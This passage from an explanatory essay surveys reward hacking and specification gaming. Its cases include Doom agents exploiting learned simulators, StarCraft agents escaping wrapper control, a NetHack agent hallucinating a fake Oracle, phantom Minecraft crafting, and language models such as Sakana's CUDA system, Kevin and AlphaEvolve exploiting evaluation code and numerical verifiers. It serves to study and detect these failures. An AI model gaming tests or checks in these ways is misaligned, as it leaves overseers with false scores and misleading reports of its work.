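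Access to the hidden state made these errors easier to exploit. When the agent plays real Doom, the predictor's hidden state serves as its memory, but Doom's program determines when a monster fires, and the agent sees only the screen. In the learned game, the hidden state determines how likely a fireball is at the next step. The controller reads that state and changes it through its actions. Evolution therefore only has to find weights that respond to the pattern preceding a fireball with a movement that disrupts the pattern. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. They didn't report a Doom controller that saw only the current frame, so nobody knows how much the access contributed.

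The rule for ending a rollout may also have been exploitable. A rollout ended only when the predicted chance of death passed a cutoff. A controller that kept that chance at 45 percent, below the cutoff, would survive indefinitely in the learned game, whereas a real player facing those odds at every step would soon die. The researchers chose the cutoff because it was more stable than deciding each death at random, and they don't mention any controller that exploited it.

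### Scores inside the learned game and in real Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the learned game with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, outcomes occur with the probabilities the predictor assigns them. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in real Doom. The gap in the last column is the score in the learned game minus the score in real Doom.

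| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in real Doom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scored 210 ± 108 in real Doom, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58. The controller trained at temperature 0.10 had the highest score in the learned game, so selecting by that score would have picked it, but it did no better than random play in the real game. Its learned-game score of 2,086 ± 140 is what would result if 99 rollouts reached the time limit and one ended 1,400 steps early.

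A large gap between the scores in the learned game and in Doom doesn't always mean that the agent found an exploit. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Almost every controller would then score near the maximum, leaving evolution little to select on, which would explain why the winner played like a random one. At 1.00 the monsters did fire, and the gap of 277 steps could come from a learned exploit or from a learned game that was a little easier than Doom. The paper doesn't give the temperature of the early experiments in which the agent extinguished fireballs.

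A negative gap doesn't rule out an exploit either, because a high temperature makes the learned game harder than Doom and can hide some cheating. Tracking whether the gap widens during training at a fixed temperature would be more informative.

### No record of when the exploit began

Ha and Schmidhuber published no such record, so their paper can't show whether the exploit appeared suddenly or gradually. Its one Doom training curve comes from a run at 1.15, the most successful setting. They also retested the best controller at intervals over 1,024 rollouts, but again in the learned game, where its highest average was 959. They used real Doom only to record the random games and to test finished controllers, so the table gives only the final gaps. In *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to rerunning the work, Ha also plots only the learned-game score. He writes that 200 generations,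 or four to five hours on 64 processors, give decent results and that continuing to about 1,800 adds little.

The set-up suggests that at a temperature of 0.10, the score probably began near its maximum, with no plateau and no jump. At higher temperatures, even a trick that worked only occasionally would have raised a controller's fitness. For example, a controller that normally lasts 300 steps but reaches 2,100 in one of its 16 rollouts would have a fitness of about 412 instead of 300. Evolution could then have gradually made the trick more reliable, and the curve would have resembled ordinary learning.

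Measuring the gap during training would have required relatively few real games. Playing 100 every 25 generations would add up to 800 over a 200-generation run, which plays 204,800 games in the learned simulator. The researchers had already recorded 10,000 real games to build that simulator.

### Why randomness helped, and its cost

The predictor describes the next state as a mixture of five overlapping possibilities for each of its 64 numbers. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. If the predictor gives one possibility a probability p, the temperature τ changes it to a value proportional to

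p^(1/τ)

As a simplified example, suppose a monster has a 1 percent chance of firing at each step when the temperature is 1, which gives about 21 fireballs in a full rollout. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to 0.01 percent, and a typical rollout contains no fireballs. At 0.1, the chance is effectively zero. At 1.15, the chance rises to 1.8 percent, or about 38 fireballs, and at 1.3 it rises to 2.8 percent, or about 60.

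Randomness also makes tricks that need a precise sequence of events less reliable. If a trick needs 20 predictions in a row to turn out well for the agent, and each does so 99 percent of the time, it works in 82 percent of attempts. At 90 percent each, it works in only 12 percent. A controller's fitness is its average over 16 rollouts, so selection then favours behaviour that works across many random outcomes, such as actually dodging.

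Too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from, since the agent sometimes dies there for no visible reason. The controller trained at temperature 1.30 averaged 753 steps in real Doom, barely enough to count as solving the task, although its scores varied much less than those of the controller trained at 1.15. The learned-game score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so finding the best temperature requires testing in the real game. The figures after the ± sign describe variation between rollouts, not between training runs, so repeating the experiment might produce a different best temperature. Ha's guide uses 1.25 and gives an expected average above 900 in real Doom.

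Adding randomness makes a wrong prediction harder to exploit but doesn't correct it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in reward leave a standard reinforcement-learning update correct on average if the errors average zero. The extra noise shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. An exploit needs an error that always favours the same behaviour, and such errors don't average out.

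### Learned simulators in 2025 and 2026

Learned simulators have become far larger, and some training inside them works well. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, whose Minecraft simulator has two billion parameters, compared with about six million in the Doom system's compressor and predictor. By practising there, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the actual game during training.

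The old problem remains, though, and there is now some evidence about how it develops over time. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a network that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. The video can show a successful grasp when the same actions would fail in reality. Success in this learned simulator could keep rising while success lagged in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that the paper calls the real environment in this experiment. The mismatch grew as the policy changed, which looks more like a slowly widening gap than a sudden discovery, at least in that system.

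Jiang and colleagues addressed the problem by recording the improved policy's behaviour and retraining the simulator on it, after which the two curves agreed better. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a loop of this kind in 2018 for harder tasks. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, adding 1,000 rollouts from the original policy to the first 1,500 raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it to 82.5 percent. The likely reason, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

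Other teams try to limit the damage from bad predictions. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts close to the decisive moment of a task, so that errors have less time to build up. *Physical AI* describes an older method that branches short imagined rollouts from real recorded states for a similar reason. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each imagined rollout is and gives doubtful ones less influence on the policy. Its estimates depend on hand-chosen signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, so unanticipated kinds of error could still affect the policy.

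The gap between predicted and actual returns can also stay small, as it did in *Dream-MPC* (2026) over 30 test episodes of one fairly simple task, Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent swings a jointed pendulum upright. The gap was probably small because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), the least accurate simulator improved robot policies' success on one group of tasks by only 0.8 points, while two more accurate ones improved it by 13.8 and 33.4.

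There is also a theoretical limit on how safe a learned simulator can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some policy B above policy A when A is better in reality:

real value of A > real value of B, but simulated value of B > simulated value of A

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof doesn't show that training will find one, or that the loss would be serious if it did. Under a looser definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which exploitation can be avoided. A Doom simulator in which no monster ever fired would pass the strict test, because it would rate all policies equally and so never rank a worse one higher, but it would be useless for training.

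Researchers now also use language models as simulators, for example to imitate websites or software tools while another model practises using them. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the simulator's responses drift away from any real environment when the agent reaches situations the simulator wasn't trained on. In Simia-RL, one of the systems the survey covers, the same language model simulates the environment and calculates the reward, so one error could distort both. Agents trained in the simulation still did better on a test of office tasks than agents trained in the real environment, possibly because the simulation behaved more consistently. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging a learned simulator by whether policies rank in the same order in it as in reality, and whether training in it improves real performance. Both checks require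 some of the testing in real environments that learned simulators are meant to reduce.

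## StarCraft and NetHack agents whose rising scores hid an exploit

A test in real Doom exposed the Doom agent's exploit. Agents in experiments with StarCraft II, NetHack and Minecraft already trained in the real game, so no such check was available. They exploited the software that researchers had put around each game to control and reward them. In StarCraft and NetHack the exploit looked like progress, but in Minecraft it seems to have held the agent back.

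### Battles that someone else fought

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) is a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's immediate surroundings. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that reaches its time limit counts as a defeat.

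Jakob Foerster's story of agents that ran out of the area where the wrapper controlled them comes from the first SMAC experiments. He told Dharna and colleagues that these experiments used no reward shaping, so the agents earned nothing for partial successes such as damaging an enemy. SMAC's unshaped reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the early experiments used the same values, then

average return = 2w − 1

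where w is the share of battles won. The rising curve was therefore the win rate, which was exactly what the researchers wanted to raise. The wins were real, too. A separate measurement of the win rate would have confirmed the apparent progress, because the only thing wrong was that the built-in AI was commanding both armies.

The exploit probably produced a smooth curve because it paid no more than an ordinary win. Suppose the built-in AI takes over in a fraction q of the battles and wins a share a of them, while the agents win a share b of the rest:

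w = qa + (1 − q)b

If the agents win 50 percent of the battles in which they leave the area and 5 percent of the others, their overall win rate is 5 percent when they never leave, 9.5 percent when they leave in a tenth of the battles, and 50 percent when they always leave. The win rate rises linearly with how often they leave. In Q\*bert, by contrast, one rollout with the bug scored as much as dozens without it.

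The agents probably didn't go through a long plateau before finding the exploit either. Untrained agents move more or less at random, and triggering this exploit took only walking, so they may have found it in the first few games. Foerster doesn't say how high the reward climbed or how long it took anyone to look at the agents' behaviour.

The level at which the curve flattened might have been a clue. In a battle between identical armies, the built-in AI should beat itself about half the time, so the average return would settle near 0. But agents that had learned only some tactics could easily produce the same average. Comparing the orders the agents sent with what their units did would be a more direct check, and it would flag any loss of control without anyone having to guess how the agents might escape.

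### Shields that grew back

SMAC's default shaped reward, which pays agents for damage, kills and winning, also had a flaw. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that regrow when nobody attacks them. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and shoot the shields down again.

This exploit leaves a trace in the return. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains how SMAC scales its reward:

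return = 20 × (damage dealt + bonuses earned) / (enemy health + enemy shields + all bonuses)

The return should therefore lie between 0 and 20, but *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can push it higher. Suppose enemy health, shields and bonuses add up to 1,000 points, of which 400 are shields. A team that strips the shields five times deals 2,000 points of damage and earns a return of 40 without killing anyone. A return a little above 20 can occur without an exploit, but a return of 40 is a good reason to watch the replay.

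The win rate is a good independent check here, because a team that keeps enemies alive until time runs out loses the battle. The problem would show up as return rising while the win rate fell, whereas in the boundary case both would rise together.

Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke out of the simulator after the team had patched the shield exploit. Foerster himself says the escape happened in the first experiments. The order matters little because the exploits arose under different rewards, but his timing is probably more reliable.

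### An Oracle that wasn't there

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that draws its world in text characters and generates a new dungeon for each game. The NetHack Learning Environment, which is used to train agents on the game, includes a task in which the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent receives a reward of 50 for standing near the Oracle and nothing for getting closer, so an agent that never reaches the Oracle gets no reward to learn from.

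Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward based on a language model's opinion of what progress in NetHack looks like. The game displays short messages, such as "The door opens." They showed the language model, Llama 2, pairs of these messages and asked which one it preferred. From 500,000 pairs they trained a smaller network that gives each message a score. The agent earned this score whenever a message appeared, provided the message scored above the median, and earned less each time the same message came back in a game. The total reward was

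0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward

On the Oracle task, agents trained on the task reward alone made no progress, and neither did agents with other exploration bonuses, which reward reaching unfamiliar situations. Motif's success rate, averaged over ten training runs, rose to about 30 percent. Dharna and colleagues cite the work's 2024 publication and give 40 percent, so the figure may have changed between versions. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

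Then they inspected the behaviour and found that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. The corpse contains a hallucinogen, and a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then found another monster and stood near it without attacking. If that monster happened to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wore off, the wrapper marked the task complete.

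The error was in the wrapper, which checked how a nearby character appeared instead of who it was. NetHack was working correctly, since hallucinating players are supposed to see the wrong things.

The exploit also left plenty of room for gradual improvement. According to Dharna and colleagues, a hallucinated monster changes its appearance every turn. NetHack has hundreds of monsters, so suppose the game picked evenly from 400 appearances. An agent that survived 100 turns beside one monster would see the Oracle with a probability of

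1 − (399/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22 percent

With 300 turns the probability would be 53 percent. As the agent became slightly more likely to survive, or to refrain from attacking, its success rate would rise a little. The resulting curve would look like that of an agent learning to find its way through a dungeon.

### What the corrected task showed

Klissarov and colleagues built a corrected version of the task, called oracle-sober, in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating, and trained new agents on it. Motif still learned the task, but its success rate was lower than before, which the 2023 paper shows only in a plot. With the message reward alone, Motif did only slightly better than the baselines.

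The result supports part of the original claim, because Motif could find the Oracle where the other methods failed. But the agents behind the original 30 percent almost never left the first level, so they would have scored close to zero under the corrected rule.

Logging the dungeon level at the moment of success would have exposed the problem without any video. The Oracle never lives on the first level, so a success recorded there could not be real. The task's designers already knew this, and the check requires no knowledge of molds or hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues did measure how deep agents went when comparing their behaviour on a different task, maximising the game's score.

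### Does better exploration find more exploits?

According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif team speculated that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful, so the agent encountered rarer game mechanics. Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should never assume an environment is free of exploits just because earlier methods found none.

Among the messages that Motif's reward network scored highest, some were about killing monsters and two were prompts about whether to eat a corpse on the floor. The reward learned from the language model's preferences therefore reinforced the opening steps of the exploit, and the task reward reinforced the last one.

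The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. As a made-up example, suppose an agent kills a yellow mold in 5 percent of games, eats it in 10 percent of those, then stands peacefully beside a monster in 10 percent of those, and sees the Oracle in 20 percent of those. All four steps happen in one game in 10,000. If the message reward raises the first two probabilities to 50 percent each, they happen in one game in 200.

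After a few successes, the task reward outweighs the message reward. Nominally, a success was worth 10 × 50 = 500, while a message with a score of 1 was worth 0.1. That would be a strong reason not to attack the hallucinated monster, even though killing it would earn a message reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can produce an exploit when combined.

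The evidence for the claim is fairly good. No other method in the same comparison found the exploit. Motif also found the Oracle much more consistently with the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, than with the 13 and 7 billion versions. In hide-and-seek, too, agents trained on small batches never reached the later strategies.

But exploration can't be the whole explanation. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning but asking it to comment on uncertainty and calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". Agents trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. These agents could evidently explore well, since they solved the harder, intended problem. Which solution an agent learned depended on small differences in the message reward, and a team that had started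 with the new wording might never have discovered the flaw.

The comparison with earlier published methods is also confounded, because Klissarov and colleagues changed the game to let agents eat any item they carried, which the standard wrapper mostly prevented. Food helps an agent survive the long wait for a mold. Their own baselines presumably had the same advantage, but earlier researchers' agents probably didn't.

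A simpler reason the flaw lasted so long is that almost nobody had reached the point where it mattered. When every method scores zero, the code that checks for success almost never processes a real or false success.

### Minecraft items that nobody crafted

In Minecraft, a stronger starting policy seems to have protected an agent from an exploit. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network, which they call a foundation model, to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. They used a second network to infer which keys the players had pressed. Bowen Baker had also led the hide-and-seek project. The team then used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller version of the model on a hard task, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes.

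Making the pickaxe requires a long chain of items. The player collects logs, makes planks and sticks, builds a crafting table, makes a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with it, and continues through iron to diamonds. The agent earned a reward for each item in the chain.

Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. A player who clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills can make the item appear without spending any materials. The game doesn't count this as crafting, and the item is useless. But the reward function checked the inventory for items, so the agent still got its reward. An agent with a phantom crafting table can't make a wooden pickaxe, so it gets stuck near the start of the chain.

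The researchers suspected that this was the main reason reinforcement learning from the foundation model got stuck. A second model, which they had trained further on videos of players' first minutes in a new world before reinforcement learning, was not misled by the glitch and did much better.

| Starting point | Average return after training | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost 0 | Never collected logs reliably |
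| Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game model | About 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games, diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent |

These results don't fit easily with the later account by Dharna and colleagues, who write that the foundation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. A player needs a working stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and the recipe book can't produce fake ore. The return of 13 can also be explained without many phantom items. Logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace are worth at most 1 point each, and iron ore is worth 4, for a total of up to 12. Coal and torches can add up to 4 more.

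Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so the glitch story probably comes from someone with inside knowledge, and it may describe a different or earlier run. Another possibility, though only a guess, is that the agent built real pickaxes but phantom furnaces. A phantom furnace would earn its point and save eight cobblestones, but it couldn't smelt anything, and smelting is where the agent stopped. Baker and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2022, saying the foundation model was so unlikely to smelt iron that reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce.

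### Why the shortcut could win

The training algorithm discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action, and the agent acted 20 times a second. Proficient players needed a median of 970 actions to make a crafting table, 1,390 for wooden tools and 2,790 for stone ones. At that pace, the point for a wooden pickaxe comes 420 actions after the table and is worth 0.999⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.66 at the time the agent makes the table. The point for a stone pickaxe is worth about 0.16. If p is the chance that an agent with a real table goes on to make a wooden pickaxe, then, counting only these two items,

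value of a phantom table = 1

value of a real table ≈ 1 + 0.66p

The real table is worth less than 0.01 more if p is 1 percent, a difference that ordinary noise would hide, and about 0.5 more if p is 80 percent. Dharna and colleagues make a similar argument in words, suggesting that once an agent regularly reaches the better items, it learns that the shortcut is a dead end.

At the start, though, the early-game model couldn't make wooden tools either. Its advantage was probably a stronger tendency to craft properly, since it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model before any reinforcement learning. The training also penalised the agent for straying from its original behaviour, more heavily at first than later, which would have preserved that tendency. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference between the models.

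No one would have identified the glitch from the curve, because a stall caused by phantom items looks the same on a plot of return as one caused by forgetting. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for straying, the early-game model's progress stalled after 100,000 games, and it never got beyond crafting tables. They attributed this to the agent forgetting skills before it could use them.

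### The logs and the behaviour

In all of these games, the reward or success figures were accurate records of what the wrapper measured.

| Game | What the researchers' figures showed | What the agents were doing | A number that would have disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Reward rising as expected | Leaving the area so that the built-in AI took over | Share of units still obeying the agents |
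| NetHack | Success of 30 to 40 percent, against almost none for other methods | Hallucinating on the first level | Dungeon level at the moment of success |
| Minecraft | Return levelling off near 13 | Collecting phantom items, according to the later account | Items obtained minus items crafted or picked up |

Watching the agents was enough to reveal the StarCraft and NetHack exploits. An agent that finds the Oracle without taking the stairs is easy to spot. Video would help less in Minecraft, where a phantom pickaxe shows up in the inventory like a real one. A viewer would have to notice that the materials hadn't gone down or that the agent never used its new tool. Dharna and colleagues don't say how the team found the glitch.

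The game's own count of crafting events would have been a better guide there, since the glitch doesn't add to it. Rewarding crafting events instead of new inventory items would have prevented the exploit, though the agents would still have needed a separate reward for mined items.

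## Language models that exploited faulty test programs

When a language model writes code or searches for a mathematical construction, its environment is a test program that runs the model's answer, checks the result and returns a score. Feldt's aircraft simulator scored programs this way in the 1990s, and the programs he evolved soon got perfect scores by producing a number the simulator couldn't handle. Today's test programs are more elaborate but can still reward a wrong answer.

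The source of the candidates has changed more. Earlier evolutionary algorithms altered their candidates at random, so a population could find a flaw only by chance. A language model rewrites programs in ways that resemble its training data, which includes many tests and discussions of how tests fail, so a single rewrite can contain a complete exploit. Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on vast amounts of internet data have not fixed the older failures and can "supercharge" them.

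### Graphics programs that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites neural-network operations to run faster on Nvidia's graphics processors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming those chips. Each task starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build neural networks. Language models translate the operation into CUDA, and an evolutionary search looks for faster versions. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system keeps a log of the optimised kernels, which are small programs that run on the chip, and finally recombines them. Sakana tried six language models, and the reasoning models among them solved the hardest tasks.

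The announcement claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but the typical result in Sakana AI's paper was much smaller. The system found a faster kernel for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52, though a few operations, such as fused 3D convolutions, ran at least 50 times as fast. The median is more reliable than the announced range, which depends entirely on the largest speed-ups. If the 20 largest of the 186 speed-ups were false, removing them would shift the median by only ten places in the ranking. However, an exploit can also produce a modest speed-up, so the median could be wrong too.

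A benchmark of this kind scores a kernel by

speed-up = time taken by the PyTorch version / time taken by the kernel

provided that the kernel's output is correct. Suppose PyTorch needs 5 milliseconds for an operation, and merely launching an empty kernel takes 0.05 milliseconds. A real improvement to 3.3 milliseconds earns a speed-up of 1.5, and a kernel that does nothing earns 100 if it passes the correctness check. The slower the original operation, the more an empty kernel gains.

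Sakana published its best kernels and a dataset of all the kernels it had discovered, which let outsiders check them. Import AI reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and that some proved bogus. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, the company admitted that its system had exploited the evaluation code to bypass checks, including those on accuracy. The company added in its statement, reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system could also find other new exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, promised a revised paper and results, and said that it had hardened the evaluation to remove "many" of the loopholes.

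The tasks came from KernelBench, whose makers have seen similar behaviour often enough to classify it. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists models that call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, and models that write a kernel but never use it. In another pattern, the kernel does nothing and the test reads its output from memory that the evaluation has reused. The first two may produce correct answers, so a more accurate comparison of outputs would not catch them.

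The lab also gives a guideline for judging whether a performance claim makes sense. One such check is to compare the claim with the chip's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the standard way takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. A chip that can perform at most 50 trillion per second needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to do this. If PyTorch takes 4 milliseconds, no working kernel that uses the standard method can be more than about 1.5 times as fast.

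A huge speed-up can still be genuine if the kernel uses a better method. One of Sakana's 50-fold results was for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its main diagonal. This only requires scaling each row by one number. With 4,096 rows, that takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for a general matrix. A kernel that skips the zeros could easily be 50 times faster than a PyTorch version that doesn't, so checking the result requires reading the code.

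In a search like this, a plot of the best speed-up would jump from about 1.5 to 100 in a single generation. The search already ranks kernels by speed, so the plot would need no extra logging. Neither the announcement nor the correction gives the generation in which the first bogus kernel appeared. Readers could look for it in the released dataset, if the dataset preserves the order in which the system produced the kernels.

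### Reinforcement learning on the same benchmark

*Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks, with several attempts at each kernel. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56 to 82 percent. The researchers found that reward hacking was "prevalent"; for example, the model could copy the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. They analysed these failures and added strict rule-based checks, though such rules work best against tricks already seen.

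Copying the reference could become common much faster than real skill. A good idea for speeding up a convolution may be useless for sorting a list, but copying passes the correctness test on every task. If the model copies in 1 percent of its attempts and fails most of its honest ones, training will reward copying a few times on nearly every task. The share of correct answers would then rise smoothly across the whole benchmark, much as the StarCraft agents' win rate probably did.

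Sakana could delete a bogus kernel from its archive without having to change its language models. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the model itself, so a habit of copying might carry over to tasks outside the benchmark.

### Mathematical scores that were too good

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same kind of evolutionary search to many subjects, including mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem.

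It appeared in the first problem they tried. Take a function, slide a copy of it sideways, and measure how much the two overlap. The question is how large the smallest overlap can be, for shifts between 0 and 1, relative to the area under the function:

score = smallest overlap / (area under the function)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated its score by numerical integration, which estimates an area from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited this method and got what the researchers call "impossibly high scores".

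Such a calculation can fail when the function is irregular. For example, sin²(1000πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.001 and rises to 1 halfway between them. Its true area between 0 and 1 is 0.5, but a program that samples it only at multiples of 0.001 will calculate an area of zero. In the formula above, estimating the area at half its true value would quadruple the score if the overlap were measured correctly, turning a legitimate 0.3 into an impossible 1.2.

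The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would restrict AlphaEvolve to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, which would remove the weakness. A step function's area is a finite sum, and its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of whole numbers of steps. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at one of those shifts (if a whole number of steps fits into the range), and the program can check them all. AlphaEvolve could still make discoveries under this restriction. On a related problem, it raised a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

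But they didn't rerun the first problem, so there is no before-and-after comparison. They would also have changed how AlphaEvolve searched. In the first attempt each call to the language model produced one function, while in their later "search mode" it produced a program that could try many functions in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. A reliable scoring program is more important in search mode because it has to score far more candidates per call.

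### An error that exact arithmetic would not have fixed

In another problem, the score could be wrong even when every individual calculation was right. The problem asks for the smallest possible share of triangles in a graph (a network of points joined by edges) that contains a given share of the possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to describe 100 graphs, and each became a dot on a plot of triangle share against edge share. The scoring program joined the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimize.

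The area soon fell below the minimum that a theorem allows. The true curve bulges upwards between certain edge shares, so a straight line between two valid dots can pass below it. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds must contain at least 22.2 percent of all possible triangles. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 11.1 percent, but the theorem's minimum is about 11.9 percent. AlphaEvolve had placed its dots so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

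Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a rule that could overestimate the area slightly but never underestimate it. More digits of precision would not have fixed the problem. Adding edges raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the edge share, and removing edges never raises it. The new program therefore drew a line of slope 3 to the right of each dot and a flat line to the left. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. This is the paper's clearest before-and-after evidence that a better verifier removed an exploit.

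The researchers caught the flaw because they already knew the answer. On an open problem, they hope to beat the previous record, and only a proven limit can show that a score is impossible. A conjectured limit is less helpful because it may be wrong. In a problem about polynomials, for example, the researchers expected AlphaEvolve to rule out everything outside a certain region, but its results indicated that the true region was slightly larger. The researchers' analysis was wrong because it had overlooked a condition on the polynomials' roots. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities that AlphaEvolve's results had suggested.

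### What exact checking costs

Computers normally store numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits. A program that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0. Physics simulators have similar rounding errors, but a mathematician can often avoid them by storing numbers as exact fractions.

Georgiev and colleagues tried both floating-point and exact-fraction verifiers on a problem whose score depends on where a function last changes sign. Rounding matters most where the function touches zero without crossing it, because a tiny error can hide a crossing or create a false one. They describe the floating-point verifier as fast but "leaky" and the exact one as slower but more reliable. For a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use fractions and extra digits. They don't report how many exploits either verifier let through, so their preference for exact fractions rests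 on experience and on the logic of the calculation.

A slow verifier leaves less time for searching. In 100 seconds, a program can test 100,000 candidates if each check takes a millisecond, but only 1,000 if each takes 100 milliseconds. For several other problems, the researchers kept the approximate arithmetic and excluded the candidates most likely to exploit it, or limited the search to objects they could check exactly.

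| Problem | What could go wrong | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cylinders that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit numerical inaccuracies | Check that all contacts occur inside a cube 100 units wide | Excludes any genuine solution that needs more room |
| Points lying on as many lines as possible | Rounding can't settle whether a point is exactly on a line | Use whole-number points and lines with rational slopes | Some arrangements don't exist on such a grid |
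| Points that form no large convex polygon | Three points may be almost in line | Reject points that are too close and triangles that are too flat | Excludes some legitimate arrangements |
| Largest sofa that fits through a 3D corridor | Standard geometry software accumulates errors | Count only cells that provably stay inside throughout | A guaranteed volume of 1.81, against an estimated 1.84 |

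Another approach is to search with a rough check and confirm the winner afterwards. To measure how large certain polynomials become on a circle, the researchers sampled a limited number of points during the search and more points at the end. This saves time unless the search exploits the rough check. In that case, the final test will reject the winner, and the search may have spent most of its time improving an invalid answer.

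The final check can also be a proof. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The program accepted an arrangement once the remaining overlaps were extremely small, and the researchers then used mathematical results to turn it into an exact solution. Spherical designs are sets of points on a sphere over which certain polynomials have the same average as over the whole sphere. For these, the researchers accepted any error below 10⁻⁸ and left certification for later, so the results are very precise candidates that have not yet been shown to be exact.

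Their strictest check was Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. For one problem, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction, a second AI system wrote a proof in ordinary language, and a third translated it into Lean. This worked in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too difficult to formalise, so people had to check it by hand.

Even an exact score can mislead. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve found real examples that slightly beat a known pattern of growth. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the examples' relatively small size and would disappear at much larger sizes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later account of work with AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design tests "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

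### A language model as part of the test

Exact checking is harder when the environment contains a language model. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve had to write programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct answer. It could use 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 to question an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function but instructed not to reveal it completely.

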